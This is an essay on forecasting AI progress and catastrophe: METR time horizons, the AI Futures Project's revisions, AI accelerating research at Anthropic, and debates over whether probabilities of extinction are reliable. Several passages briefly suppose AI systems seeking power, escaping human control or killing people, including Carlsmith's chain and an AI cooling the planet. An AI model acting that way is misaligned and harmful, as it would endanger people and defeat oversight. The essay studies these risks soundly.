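Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, in ten years it would grow about 140,000-fold, reaching tasks that take a person about 220 working years. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about a billion-fold, reaching tasks that take a person 1.7 million working years.

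Dates are less sensitive than this, because forecasters mostly want to know when the horizon will pass some useful length. But they disagree on what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether automating a company's coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. The table starts from the Mythos result and counts 2,000 working hours a year.

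| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| One year | 5.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 years | 9.3 years | 5.3 years |

All six answers fall within ten years, which is a point in favour of extrapolation if the trend lasts. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. METR's data go back to 2019, so by this rule the trend will probably last roughly another seven years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves by fitting each to past data and checking how well it predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability.

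It is less clear that the horizon measures useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that gap persists, the table's dates are too early even if METR's trend continues exactly.

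### The AI Futures Model

A line on METR's chart also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. The AI Futures Model includes it, in three stages. It first extends the time-horizon trend to an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The trend slows if chips, money or researchers become scarce, and speeds up as AI does more of the research. The model then estimates how long AI will take to become a Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires matching the best human researchers at "research taste", the ability to choose experiments well and learn from them. In the last stage AI improves itself, and the outcome depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before.

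Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months, and even infinitely many would take only 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years. When research taste is the only thing improving, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 1.2 in the model's median case, but it is below 1 in 38% of simulations.

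Each simulation draws its inputs at random from ranges that the forecaster chooses. The AI Futures Project says only some inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, when the horizon was set to grow exponentially instead of faster than exponentially. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

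### Four revisions in a year

The Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The scenario described AI taking over AI research in 2027, although Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The median dates of Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, have since moved both earlier and later.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
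|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the new model put a similar coding milestone about five years later than the old model had. Roughly two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out the increasing difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated the early speedup from AI. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, the computing needed for experiments added another, and updated estimates of other inputs added the last.

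The forecast dates moved earlier again in April, mostly because of new measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised test and strong results from new AI systems. Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

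In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added extrapolations of AI companies' revenue and of how much AI speeds up coding, but the forecast dates changed little. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled coding speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding twenty times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Kokotajlo was more confident because three methods gave similar dates, but one person had chosen the inputs for all three.

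The largest change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate. Lifland and colleagues report that in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

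They responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering makes sense if the model is sound and only its inputs were wrong. But a result to which the model assigned a probability of less than 4% is also evidence against the model. If another model had assigned it 40%, the result would raise the odds of that model relative to this one at least tenfold. The Project looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

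The new evidence is also uncertain. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, its contribution would be about 1.3. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that is the top of the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would not have been very surprising.

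### Fragility or learning

Critics can fairly question the value of a ten-year forecast whose central date moves by years within months. In December 2025, Lifland gave about a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by mid-2027. Eleven months later, Lifland's median for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* asks whether forecasters should react so strongly to a few points on one graph, and argues that they should have changed their forecasts months sooner. It still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

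The Project defends its revisions by saying that forecasts *should* move when evidence arrives, and that it promised updates in both directions. But calibration limits how much a probability should move. If it starts at *p*, the squares of all its later changes should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average by the time the outcome is clear. Starting from 20%, the total is 0.16, which a single jump to 60% already reaches. A forecaster who repeatedly jumped that far and back would be reacting to noise. Four revisions are too few to test the Project this way, but its public record will eventually make the test possible.

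The April revision mostly followed new measurements, as revisions to a good forecast should, but the December revision mostly corrected the model. This means the earlier range of dates had left too little room for mistakes in the model. Lifland had allowed for some, with a personal median of 2030 when the old model gave December 2028.

Correcting one visible mistake doesn't always improve a forecast, because another mistake may have been cancelling it out. The December corrections lowered the model's estimate of AI's early contribution to research and made the forecast dates later. If METR's estimate is right, that contribution is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at only 65% of the expected pace, later raised to 75%. In December, Kokotajlo had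 noticed that the new model conflicted with an intuition that events would follow the scenario a year or two late. Kokotajlo mostly went with the model, but the November evidence was closer to the intuition.

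## The case that such probabilities are too unreliable to use

When Lifland moved a forecast from about 2030 to 2027, METR's measurements explained much of the change. A forecaster who raises the chance of human extinction from 1% to 2% usually has no measurement to cite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should therefore not base policy on such numbers.

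Part of the argument is political. A government that stops companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download burdens those companies and their users, so it owes them reasons they could accept. Odds on a horse race need no such justification, because people can decline the bet. An expert estimate of 3% is a poor reason for the policy if the experts can't explain how they arrived at it.

### Past cases, theories and track records

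Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, to a theory, or to a record of good forecasts.

Past cases work well for estimating risk in car insurance, where choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. They work less well in geopolitics. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

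A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a comparison with the brain's computing power, such as Cotra's. Its assumptions are much less well supported, and it doesn't address whether people would stay in control.

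A forecaster's skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another, which is why few people would believe a good election forecaster who announced that aliens will land next year. In the XPT, short-run accuracy was not correlated with views on long-run risk, so a minister can't use the accuracy scores to decide whom to believe. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. The written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

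Pooling forecasts can't help much if the forecasters share a bias. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if later tournaments reward people for predicting each other's answers, as the XPT did, participants will start from the XPT's published medians. Estimates might then converge without new evidence.

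They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI cite high estimates and so bear the burden of proof. That is reasonable in a debate about restrictions, but their argument applies equally to very low estimates. No reference class, tested theory or track record supports an estimate of one in a billion either, so anyone who relies on that number to dismiss the risk also bears the burden of proof.

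### What governments should do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful and don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they urge care even with these. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the criteria for parity required only good results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it gives policymakers very little information. On extinction, they advise rejecting restrictions on AI development and choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

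They developed this view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal". A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separates economic effects from deliberate misuse. Economic effects take time because companies have to build products and reorganise work, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. The essay therefore relies on resilience against misuse, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to harsher, less effective restrictions.

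By November 2026 they were putting more emphasis on how much AI might transform society. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a non-profit research organisation and describes its outlook with a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take this potential, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles that slow AI's effects. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the neglected quadrant, where people take both seriously. For example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster.

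They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on easily checked tasks and its results on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as an early warning.

The case for resilience relies on forecasts, though not on a probability of extinction. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that powerful models will remain widely available, which is one reason it favours resilience over keeping models out of dangerous hands. It also predicts that people and organisations will set the pace of change. If that is wrong and AI's effects arrive within months, defences that take years to build will come too late.

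### How accuracy falls with distance

Tetlock's research is the best evidence on whether ten years is too far ahead to forecast. His early work, published in 2005, mostly covered political events one to five years away, and the main study had no data on longer horizons. Experts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened and had trouble beating simple base rates. Reviewers often exaggerated this into a finding that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

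However, Tetlock had asked a few people about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 13 forecasters questioned in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" rows show the score from giving every case the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

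| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse over longer periods partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which makes outcomes harder to guess. Comparing forecasters with the base rate adjusts for this. The nuclear specialists' score was a third of the base-rate score at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, forecasters beat the base rate by about a third at ten years but by only about an eighth at 25. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders, perhaps because bomb engineering follows better-understood rules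 than the break-up of a state.

So a ten-year horizon doesn't make forecasting hopeless. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, and they admit this made the questions easier. Of the countries on the nuclear list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. AI changes much faster, and few people would claim to know the causes of an AI takeover as well as specialists knew the signs of a weapons programme.

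The study also provides almost no evidence about very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so they would have recorded both a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-25 chance as zero. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero.

A question about nuclear war shows the difficulty. In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody did, but the others would have scored better if there had been a nuclear war before 2007. Even 25 years without one isn't enough to tell who had the better estimate. If the risk had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in that time. Tetlock and colleagues accept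 that the true risk could have been that high or a billion times smaller.

Supporters of forecasting tournaments concede much of this. Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, wrote before the XPT that tournaments are badly suited to forecasting existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. They responded by calling for better methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the results should be kept out of policy.

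### Taleb's objection: how large is the loss?

Even perfect probabilities for yes-or-no questions might not be what a government needs. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall give an average loss of 2.3%, so betting on a fall makes sense even though a rise is more likely.

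Disasters can mislead in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths, but this treats every such disaster as if it killed exactly a million. The true figure depends on how quickly larger disasters become rarer. In a fat-tailed distribution they become rarer so slowly that the largest account for much of the total. For one common family, with *K* as the threshold and *P* as the chance of exceeding it:

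expected loss from events above *K* = *K* × *P* × *α*/(*α* − 1)

The tail index *α* is lower when very large disasters are more common. The formula works only if *α* is above 1. Otherwise, the average loss is infinite unless something limits it, such as the number of people alive.

| Tail index *α* | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 1.15 | 77,000 |
| 0.5, with at most eight billion deaths | 1.8 million |

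The same 1% forecast is consistent with every row. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) studied 2,500 years of pandemics and found that death tolls were extremely fat-tailed. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) used COVID-19 to argue that single-number forecasts are unsuitable for such risks.

For AI, this matters little in forecasts of extinction, where the number of deaths is fixed at everyone alive. The death toll of an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity can vary by a factor of ten at most. But the LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. That covers anything from a bad train crash to the end of civilisation, so the forecast is almost useless for estimating the expected loss.

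Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure the size of catastrophes. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon, to give analysts quick feedback, and events with chances between 10% and 90%, to avoid questions that were too easy or too hard. They argue that better forecasts can still help a cautious government. In their illustration, an official who wants to catch 84% of real threats has to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases when relying on superforecasters, and 67% with ordinary forecasters. They add that caution also requires *some* judgement of probability, because otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

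They concede, though, that they expect the benefits of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. Nobody knows how rare an event must be before training and selection stop helping.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) questioned whether raising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Perhaps it wouldn't, but Tetlock, Lu and Mellers gave a better example, in which a briefing raises a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the likely size of the pandemic stays the same, the expected loss rises tenfold.

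A compromise may be possible using Taleb and colleagues' own mathematics. They write the expected loss as a threshold *K* times the probability *P* of exceeding it, plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding every higher threshold. A panel could estimate the chances of an AI disaster that kills more than 50 people, more than a million and more than 800 million, and use the answers to sketch the whole curve. This would meet the objection that one probability leaves out the size of the loss. However, forecasters have shown the least skill on the part of the curve that matters most.

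### Reporting a range

A forecaster who can't honestly choose between one in a million and one in 100 as the probability of a catastrophe could report both as the ends of a range. Philosophers and risk analysts call this an imprecise or interval probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains such ranges with coin flips. In those terms, this forecaster thinks the catastrophe is more likely than 20 heads in a row but less likely than six in a row.

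The range also describes how the forecaster would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 million if the catastrophe happens and someone is left to collect. The forecaster would buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $10,000, but would refuse to trade at prices in between, whereas someone with a single probability would have a single fair price.

Reducing the range to one number can hide whether the forecaster chose the median or the mean, which may be far apart. Suppose the forecaster spreads belief evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across the four orders of magnitude in the range. The median is then one in 10,000, but the mean is about one in 920, because the highest values contribute most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean, although the median may be closer to what they would call their belief.

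A decision-maker can still do a lot with the range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids predicting the chance of catastrophe and asks how high a chance a society should accept in return for faster growth. The same approach works for safety spending. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if the probability is above this level:

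break-even probability = cost ÷ (8 billion × $1 million × 0.1)

| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability | Worth it, if the range is one in a million to one in 100? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | One in 8 million | Yes, throughout |
| $10 billion | One in 80,000 | Depends on the true figure |
| $10 trillion | One in 80 | No, throughout |

The government can decide on the cheapest and the most expensive programmes without choosing a single estimate. For the $10 billion programme, it needs a rule for which estimate to use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that regulators can use the top of a range to be cautious or the bottom to avoid unnecessary burdens. The programme is worth $8 trillion at the top and $0.8 billion at the bottom, so the rule determines whether it is worth its cost. The government could also pay for research to narrow the range.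 *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing the steps from a hazard to the harm and estimating how likely each scenario is.

Forecasters who give a range instead of a single probability still have to choose its ends. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. A range that included both would rarely settle anything. A narrower range would exclude someone's estimate, and the reasons for excluding it are open to the same doubts as a single probability. A range for known scenarios also leaves out the possibility of dangers that nobody has thought of, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls "radical uncertainty".

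### Can a government avoid choosing odds?

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government relies on probabilities whether or not it writes them down. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that beliefs about one-off events already underlie policy. On the figures above, a government that weighs costs against expected deaths and rejects the $10 billion programme is acting as if the probability were below one in 80,000.

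This reply is good, but it proves less than it seems to, because turning the programme down is consistent with any probability below the break-even point, whether one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The government has to judge only whether the risk is above or below that point, which is easier than estimating the risk. Writing the break-even point down also has an advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor overlook. A government contradicts itself if it turns down this programme but pays for another that makes sense only if the risk is above one in 1,000, and without numbers nobody may notice.

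Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it. The reader added that the essay's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible is incomplete, because a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

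Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline, which counts against simple probabilities of doom. Estimates of asteroid risk can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, which gives a starting point for judging a deflection programme. AI forecasts can't make a similar assumption, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. An official therefore needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, which a headline probability doesn't show.

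Replacing numbers with vague words doesn't solve these problems. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) recommends numbers because people can read almost anything into a verbal prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers end up as vague impressions anyway. They cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission claimed to be a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for probabilities about a thousand times lower, or about one in 7,000. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

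## The case that extremely small probabilities can be justified

Anyone who buys one ticket in a lottery with 100 million equally likely tickets has a one in 100 million chance of winning. A forecaster who refused to go below one in a million would have to give every ticket at least that chance, and the chances would add up to at least 100 instead of 1. If the jackpot were $50 million, the forecaster would value a ticket at $50 or more, when it is worth 50 cents on average.

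If a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, the chance that it wins and that a fair ten-sided die rolled after the draw shows a seven is one in a billion.

Even people who are very worried about AI accept numbers this small for narrow enough events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Ten years contain about 316 million seconds, so if every second is equally dangerous, the chance that it happens in a particular second is about one in three billion. The dispute is whether anyone can justify such a small number for the whole decade.

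Evidence can also quickly change the mind of someone who starts with a tiny probability. Suppose a newspaper prints the correct winning lottery number 99.9% of the time. Before opening it, a reader gives ticket 48,211,907 a one in 100 million chance of winning. Seeing that number in print should multiply the reader's odds by about 100 billion, making the reader about 99.9% sure that the ticket won. The change is so large because a misprint could have produced any of 100 million numbers and would almost never produce that one.

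### Small numbers from counting and physics

Some tiny probabilities come from simple counting. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) uses figures of roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. A forecaster who, out of modesty, refused to go below one in 1,000 for any flight would be very badly calibrated, because that rate implies 100 serious accidents a day.

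When an event is too rare to estimate its probability by counting past cases, physical data can help. Asteroids a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Those ten kilometres wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hit about once in 100 million years. Impacts by asteroids ten times wider are therefore about 200 times rarer. If the pattern continues, an asteroid at least 27 kilometres wide hits about once in a billion years, so the chance in any year is about one in a billion.

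That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but it could hardly be too low by a factor of a thousand. If it were, the Earth would have had about 600 such impacts since animals first appeared, and the Moon would have craters from a similar bombardment. Geologists can check for these consequences even though nobody has observed a billion years of impacts.

### "Advancing Certainty"

komponisto (2010), in *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argued that people who pride themselves on avoiding overconfidence often overcorrect. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had doubted that he could make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. komponisto thought the image of a million statements was misleading. At one every ten seconds, they would take nearly four months without sleep, and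 anybody would slip up from exhaustion. But exhaustion has nothing to do with how strong the evidence is. komponisto suggested imagining instead that you program your beliefs into a computer, feed in the facts of thousands of cases, and ask how many of the verdicts on the screen are wrong.

The more important claim is that doubting a very small probability also requires reasons. People who distrust such probabilities often cite famous scientists who were confidently wrong, such as Lord Kelvin, who calculated that evolution by natural selection was impossible. komponisto replied that scientists have since found Kelvin's mistakes and can avoid them, so his failure is weaker evidence against a calculation made today.

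GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a common rule that people who lack confidence in a model should avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. This rule can fail, for example with a lottery. Someone who doubts their calculated chance of winning the jackpot should fall back on their prior knowledge that hardly anyone wins, rather than move their estimate towards 50%.

Commenters under *Advancing Certainty* objected that human brains make mistakes whatever the evidence. One pointed to experiments in which people who claim to be 99% sure are wrong about 40% of the time. komponisto agreed that such results should count for something, but argued that physicists who calculate an extremely small chance that a marble statue will wave its arm surely shouldn't raise it to 1% because of them.

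komponisto is right that "never go that low" is a claim that needs defending. The imaginary computer helps less than it seems to, though. It never gets tired, but if the beliefs fed into it contain a mistake, thousands of verdicts could be wrong together, and opponents of tiny probabilities build their main argument on mistakes of that sort. One commenter offered a better test, which is whether people are in a strong position to calculate the odds. They are for millions of lottery tickets and flights. For AI, someone has to show it.

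### Multiplying steps

When there is nothing to count, forecasters often list the steps that an event requires and multiply their probabilities. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, and ten at 80% give 11%. To reach one in a billion in ten steps, each would need a probability of about 13%. For three steps the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) × P(C, if A and B happen)

A chain of steps is never more likely than any single step in it, but this doesn't favour low estimates. Hadshar quotes a chain by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered whether by 2070 people could build AI systems that plan and act on their own, whether they would have strong incentives to, whether systems that don't seek power would be much harder to build than ones that do, and whether some would then cause over $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith's probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply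 to 13.5%. Further steps brought the chance of an existential catastrophe down to about 5%. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed the argument, put it at one in five million. These estimates differ by a factor of 250,000, so the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities people assign to the steps.

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used the method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), a much-discussed entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human costs, or about $25 an hour. They meant each probability below to be conditional on success at the earlier steps.

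| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
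| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps give about 1.1%, and the last five give a 38% chance of avoiding every kind of derailment.

### Correlated steps and alternative paths

The most common complaint was that the steps depend on each other. For example, cheap AI would give investors a strong reason to build chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this, and that their 46% estimate for chips and electricity would otherwise have been much lower.

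The essay was less successful with war. Its estimate was meant to be conditional on the earlier steps, but it is easy to keep picturing the present world when making such an estimate. A critic pointed out that a 30% chance of derailment makes sense while the supply of advanced chips depends on Taiwan, but an earlier step assumes that the world has massively expanded production. One author called this a great criticism and accepted that they had perhaps stuck too closely to today's factories.

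A second objection is harder to answer. In the longest exchange under Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay, a critic argued that success doesn't require every step, because for many of them strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI can manage with clumsier robots. The critic compared this to adding five random numbers drawn from bell curves. The total is above average half the time, but all five numbers are above average only one time in 32. The reply was again that the essay used conditional probabilities. This doesn't answer the objection, because even correct conditional probabilities would give the one-in-32 chance that all five numbers are above average, when the relevant question is whether the total is.

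Another critic noticed that the essay counts events that could knock AI off course but none that could push it forward. Suppose there are three possible surprises of the second sort, each with a 5% chance of putting AI on track. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the total becomes:

0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = about 14%

That is roughly 35 times the original estimate. The critic admitted that the surprises might need to be enormous if AI would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, but even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%. An author replied that including such scenarios was "very reasonable" and would give much higher probabilities, which concedes most of the critic's point.

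Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance of winning was about 2%. A defender of the method answered that a couple of examples prove little, and that businesses do well when they estimate sales one step at a time, from a customer seeing an advert to paying. That is a fair reply, but a business can count how many customers it loses at each step.

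Breaking an event into pieces can also make it look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the danger of adding up many routes to the same outcome. If a disaster could happen by 20 separate routes, each with a 0.1% chance, and a forecaster puts each at 1%, the sum is 20% instead of 2%.

### The steps that events have tested

About three and a half of the essay's twenty years have passed without anything derailing AI, which is only weak evidence about the last five steps. If the risk of derailment is the same every year, getting this far raises the chance of avoiding it for all twenty years from 38% to 45%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.47%.

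The evidence is less favourable to the essay's estimates for the software steps. One of the essay's authors told the critic who wrote at greatest length that their main disagreement was probably about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. METR has tentatively found that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which supports the critic's view. The steady growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete also makes the essay's 60% estimate for algorithms seem low. However, software tasks are poor evidence about the second step, because a program can practise them millions of times. The same author doubted that an AI could learn to teach children to swim through that kind of trial and error.

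The third step, at 16%, lowers the estimate the most. It assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. The critic tested this against driving. If driving takes 1% of a brain, a self-driving car should need at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, but existing ones used about 10¹⁴. The author called this an excellent argument but resisted it, arguing that the cars would cope badly with an unfamiliar city. Driverless taxis have since spread to several more American cities, which weakens that defence, although companies still map and test each new city first.

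The essay's 0.4% estimate now looks too low, mainly because it leaves out some ways of succeeding. But nobody can yet call it refuted, because robots, chips and electricity remain mostly untested at the scale the essay requires. The LEAP experts' forecast of about 20% by 2039 isn't directly comparable, since it is for an AGI that needn't do any physical work.

### Fault trees and the 1975 reactor study

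Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by drawing a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works backwards through everything that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together and add the probabilities of failures that are each enough on their own. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

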